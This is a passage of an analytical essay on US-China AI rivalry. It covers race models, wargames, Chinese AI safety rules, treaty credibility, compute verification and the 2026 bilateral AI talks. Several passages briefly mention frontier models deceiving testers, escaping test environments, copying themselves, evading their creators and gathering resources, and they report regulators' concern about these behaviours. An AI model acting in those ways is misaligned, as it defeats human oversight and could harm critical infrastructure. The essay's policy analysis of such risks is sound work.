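In the much gloomier model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), states race however large the catastrophe might be, because a state that holds back gives up the chance of winning but can still be destroyed in a disaster its rival causes. Root (2026) is more hopeful. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adding shared risks such as misuse or loss of control to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

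An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows that the disagreement depends on whether a government thinks building superintelligence is riskier than holding back. Suppose the United States thinks its own project has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. It will then choose to build, and should hold back only if an agreement would reduce the chance of China building to less than 10%. A leader in Beijing could make the same calculation, but would probably put the chance of the United States building superintelligence much higher, because American laboratories are ahead and openly say they want to build it.

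### What players do in simulation games

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, cites a game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues used to study what governments might do. Players whose countries were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought a state in that position would probably feel justified in attacking if it had no treaty protecting its independence. *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't separate players acting as China from others who were behind.

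Such games are weak evidence about Chinese leaders. The players are seldom Chinese officials and risk nothing by starting a war. They usually know from the rules that very powerful AI will arrive, whereas a real leader would have to decide whether to believe it. An afternoon's game also leaves out the ministries and generals who might delay an attack. But games can reveal options that planners have missed, and the attacks show that people who believe a rival is about to win can persuade themselves to use force.

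### How Beijing has read American actions

In 2026 Chinese leaders had to respond to an American lead in AI that had practical military uses. Chinese officials were already worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which the National Security Agency was reportedly using to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. They saw the model as a danger whether or not it was close to AGI.

American release practices may add to the suspicion. Laboratories can now give the government a new model 30 days before release, so Chinese agencies could reasonably assume that American intelligence services had already used it by the time it became public. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies a similar delay in a model of competing AI companies, in which the longer a company can hide new capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before a rival responds. If Chinese officials reason the same way, they will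 take each public release as a sign that something stronger exists.

American executives have also described their aims in ways that would alarm the Chinese Communist Party. Katzke and Futerman quote an essay in which Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991". The Chinese party associates 1991 with the fall of the Soviet Communist Party rather than, as many Americans do, with the peaceful end of the Cold War.

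The Chinese government's known responses have been fairly restrained. It drafted export controls, tightened its hold on AI staff, supported domestic chips and talked to Washington about AI incidents. It seems to be trying to catch up, protect itself and negotiate all at once. Any cyber-espionage or preparation for sabotage would be secret, so China may be less cautious than it looks from the public record. Chinese security agencies also have a reason to stress the threat from Mythos, because doing so could bring them money and authority.

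### What depends on the type of government

Any government that was behind would have reason to spy, protect its nuclear forces and try to catch up. Democracies have also taken big risks in such races. The United States put speed ahead of safety in developing its atomic bomb, partly because it was unsure how much progress Germany had made. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and he kept worrying until after the first test, even though calculations showed this was improbable. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

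Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy also cuts its precautions when it races an autocracy, so one careless government makes both more dangerous. This result follows from their assumption and isn't evidence about AI. An autocrat may care less about casualties yet greatly fear a system that could escape his control, and Xi has repeatedly warned of that danger.

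A dictator would also see a different danger at home. Katzke and Futerman warn Americans that superintelligence could destroy their democracy, but that wouldn't deter a dictator, who might welcome a system that made him harder to remove. He would worry that the head of the project or a general might use it against him. As in the earlier survival example, a foreign threat could push him towards a fast project, while fear of a coup could push him back towards a slower one that he controlled.

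An authoritarian leader is also more likely than a democratic one to misjudge how close the rival is. Democracies make this mistake too, and the Americans made it over Soviet missiles. But in Operation RYaN, Moscow wanted alarming reports, so KGB officers sent ones they didn't believe. Chinese officers who feared missing an American breakthrough might do the same, and few people around Xi would dare to tell him he was overreacting.

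That makes a mistaken attack more likely than if someone could overrule the leader, though probably still unlikely between nuclear powers. The studies of conflict suggest that personalist leaders are more willing to use force, and Xi is a borderline case. Putin is more clearly a personalist leader and has a large nuclear arsenal, but he has no AI project that could catch up, so he would have more reason than Xi to rely on sabotage and threats. The Gulf monarchies have no nuclear weapons and depend on American chips, so they would probably try to buy access from whoever was ahead.

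## Could they slow down, and would an agreement hold?

A leader can have reasons to slow AI down whether the country is ahead or behind. In January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who coordinates Chinese research, answered a question about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos by comparing it to driving on an expressway. He said a driver "would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal" without working brakes (official English account, Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation*, 2025). He added that China would avoid "excessive international competition", and that a disorderly race between countries would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

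Shih told Patel that Ding's remarks were "extremely revealing". He paraphrased them as saying that China can't go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are, so it has to develop them at the same time. Ding was more confident than that. He said China already had robust regulations and could manage AI well, and a separate translation by Geopolitechs includes the same claim. He compared controls on AI to good brakes, which let a driver go faster. He was also speaking to foreign executives and politicians whom he wanted to reassure. His remarks are good evidence that a senior Chinese leader thinks AI needs controls, but not that he would accept slower progress to get them.

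### What the brakes would be for

Shih expects the party to place people who can "put their foot on the brake" in every government agency and company that uses AI. Shih infers that DeepSeek has a shutdown team. When Patel asked what would make that team step in, Shih gave the example of AI-generated material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, spreading faster than censors could delete it. If the party mainly fears subversive content, an off switch is a good safeguard, because shutting down the service stops the content.

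An off switch is less useful for stopping a rival from using AI against the party, because a general plotting a coup wouldn't switch off his own copy. The government would have to guard the model's parameters, limit who could give the system orders, and require more than one agency to approve sensitive uses. For foreign models, it would need better cyber-defence instead. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

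China's long experience of censoring the internet is little help in preventing a loss of control over AI. Developers would need to test a system for deception and attempts to escape before connecting it to anything important, and be ready to stop training it. Switching it off works only if someone notices the problem in time and the system hasn't already copied itself elsewhere. Chinese officials recognise this danger. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, said on 1 September that frontier models bypassing their test environments and attacking real systems called for particular vigilance.

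### What Chinese rules require

By late 2026 China had many official documents on AI safety but few binding duties that applied specifically to frontier models.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | In force | Clearance before a public launch, with much of the attention on content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance, third version in September 2026 | Technical countermeasures for listed risks |
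| Emergency-response guideline | Guidance | Severity levels, response teams and drills |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | In force, but in general terms | Better ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| National standard on agent safety | Drafting has begun | Mandatory once adopted, details unknown |
| Testing and certification system | Cabinet called for it in June 2026 | Details unknown |
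| Export controls on AI | Draft, with registration already compulsory | No exports of models that are good at escaping test environments or copying themselves |

The governance framework is the broadest of these. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the 2025 version paired specific risks with technical countermeasures and called for a system of safety assessments, though the science of measuring AI safety was immature everywhere, including China. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* classes it as a technical document, so ignoring it isn't a crime.

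The emergency guideline has four levels of severity. According to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety group Concordia AI, the top level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level below. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets a much higher bar of at least billions of dollars in damage, which matches the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. Its examples are an AI system that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction and one that evades its creators and gathers resources. The guideline's own examples suggest that officials were thinking mostly about content and data when they wrote it.

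Official attention has since shifted toward frontier risks. AI Safety in China reports that the country's first national standards on AI security, from 2025, dealt with current harms and not frontier risks, but that in February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety tests. The May policy on agents lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and directs developers to improve their safeguards, but sets no level that a system must reach. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says the mandatory standard now in preparation would be the first of its kind in the world. Trivium China, in *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026), interprets the June cabinet meeting as a sign that the government is preparing to control model releases.

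Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* explains that China's draft export controls would prohibit the export of AI with a high success rate at escaping test environments or replicating itself. A Chinese laboratory could still build such a system and use it in China. No published Chinese rule seems to require a laboratory to stop training a model that fails a test for loss of control.

The companies haven't filled the gap. Several signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none had fulfilled them a year later, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving among the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

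### Could Xi order a halt?

Xi could probably order a halt more easily than an American president could. China has only a handful of leading laboratories, and each needs licences, electricity and official goodwill. No independent court could delay the order, as the crackdown on private tutoring showed.

Making everyone obey would be harder. Local governments have borrowed heavily to build data centres and need customers for them. The ban on cryptocurrency mining, also in 2021, is a useful precedent because mining, like AI, uses warehouses full of chips and a lot of power. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from about a third in June 2021 to zero in July, but was back above a fifth by September. The centre thought many miners had been hiding their location. A laboratory training a frontier model would find it harder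 to hide, though, because training takes thousands of chips working closely together, while mining machines work well in small groups.

Enforcement would also depend on what Beijing measured. Local officials might shut data centres as eagerly as they enforced zero-COVID if inspectors counted the ones still running. But Xi's vague warnings against overbuilding had little effect, and an official who wanted to protect a local laboratory could describe its training run as ordinary work for AI Plus. Local officials would have no control over chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. Hardly anybody would know if the party stopped the commercial laboratories but exempted a military one.

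### When an authoritarian promise is credible

An authoritarian leader can sign an agreement with little risk that anyone at home will block it. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and the next president may abandon a deal that never went to the Senate, as Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Xi has no such problem, but he could also break an agreement without asking anyone, and few independent people could expose him. An American engineer who discovered a secret violation could take it to a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer would risk a long prison sentence for doing so.

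The evidence on whether regime type affects compliance is mixed. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that non-democracies and major powers were more likely to break their alliance commitments. The United States belongs to one of those groups and China to both. *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (Mattes and Rodríguez 2014) found that single-party regimes cooperate with other states more than personalist ones do. If that's right, China's promises may have become less reliable as Xi has gained power over the party. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) found that countries with a strong rule of law were more likely to honor promises to keep their currencies convertible, but democracy by itself didn't help.

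These findings are hard to apply to AI because governments mostly sign agreements they expect to keep. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data and concluded that much of the treaty's apparent effect came from which countries had chosen to sign. A cap on AI would require a government to give up something it badly wanted, and few past agreements have done that. In one discouraging case, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its own biological weapons programme.

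The basic incentive is simple enough to write down. Suppose cheating is worth G to a leader if nobody finds out and costs him L if somebody does, and the chance of detection is p. He does better to keep his promise when

p ≥ G / (G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 30, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If AGI then seems close and G rises to 90, the chance must be 75%. An agreement could therefore hold for years and fail when it mattered most. A leader who truly feared losing control of AI would gain less from cheating, so G would be smaller and weaker inspections would be enough. This is one reason it matters what Chinese leaders really believe about that risk.

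### What inspectors could and couldn't detect

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. Some, such as satellite images and estimates of power use, need no cooperation from the suspected country. Others depend on inspectors getting access to a site or on special features in the chips.

Suppose an agreement limited training runs to 10²⁶ calculations, the figure in China's draft export controls. If each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about the practical speed of an Nvidia H100, a run of that size would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts. Foreign intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing a site like that.

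They would have much more trouble finding out what the chips were doing, because a data centre serving chatbot users looks much like one training a new model. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors can later check whether the developer's records account for the work. Somebody would also have to track every advanced chip, and smugglers have already brought an unknown number into China.

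Other violations might leave almost no trace. Inspectors who count chips can't detect a better algorithm or a model improved by training it on a rival's answers. They could also miss work split among many small sites. A fixed limit would also go out of date. If the compute needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, after two years about 3,200 chips could do what had taken 29,000.

Better verification means letting foreigners into a country's most sensitive laboratories. Chinese security officials would worry about theft and about giving the Americans a list of targets for sabotage. American officials would have the same worries about Chinese inspectors. According to The Tribune, Anthropic has proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not.

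### The talks with Washington

Existing agreements are far more modest than a cap on AI. When the Biden administration first proposed talks, it got "essentially a cold shoulder", a former American official recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* Chinese leaders agreed to talk after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead, and that they would give up little by talking. The governments met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted relief from export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

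In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to restart official AI talks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this as the end of a two-year freeze. In September the two leaders set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's term "super intelligence" instead of AI and promises the next exchange "by November" instead of "in November".

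The two sides disagreed more about what the dialogue was for. A Chinese negotiator told state media that Beijing wanted to settle what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reports that state media also called for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 29 September Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI at all, because it would hold back American companies.

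The channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, it is unclear how the first country's government would show that this wasn't a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed this out in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But the White House announcement doesn't define what counts as an incident, and an investor quoted in the Straits Times article asked who would be at each end of the line.

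Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. Xi asked for coordination on AI safety, and Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Reports of the summit did not make clear whether the AI dialogue had held its own session that month.

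The talks also depend on the rest of the US-China relationship. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

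### How Beijing answered calls for a slower pace

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Chinese state media and the foreign ministry reacted with hostility. China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that writes its rules before inviting anyone, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Global Times saw a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering".

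This is a little surprising, because a country that is behind should welcome a pause by the leader. But Amodei, who started the discussion, wanted a slowdown short enough to keep China behind, and American export controls would presumably have stayed in place. Kendra Schaefer argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but rejects the idea that Chinese progress is the problem.

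Trump also rejected a slowdown. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Neither government agreed to slow anything down (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

### Is the safety talk sincere?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China's interest in AI safety talks is mostly tactical. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicts that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with the greatest possible pressure on export controls. The Chinese side used the Geneva talks, which were about safety, to ask for chips, which supports his view. China's weak rules on frontier models also support it. A LessWrong post with the same title as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek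 secretly tests its models for dangerous abilities, but puts the chance that it does so to the highest standard at less than one in five.

But much of the Chinese material is written for officials and engineers at home, who are an unlikely audience for a diplomatic bluff. The party also has selfish reasons to fear AI that nobody can control. A report from the World Internet Conference, which China hosts, mentioned risks to "human survival" and proposed international emergency procedures, according to AI Safety in China. Xi's July speech is consistent with either sincere concern or a bluff.

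Chinese leaders could be sincerely afraid of AI and still use the subject to bargain for chips. Their treatment of their own companies is a better test of sincerity than their requests to Washington. Work on the mandatory standard for agents began without any American concession on chips, which is some evidence that their fear is sincere. The LessWrong post suggests a more demanding test, whether China adopts a binding law at least as strong as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. China had no such law in late 2026, though experts had drafted proposals.

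Even if the government is sincerely afraid, it might not be open about accidents. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could turn Beijing against open-weight releases. Judging by its handling of COVID-19, Schaefer also expects Beijing to clamp down before it shares what happened. If so, American officials would probably learn of a serious Chinese accident from their own intelligence agencies, or from the damage, before anyone in Beijing used the new channel.
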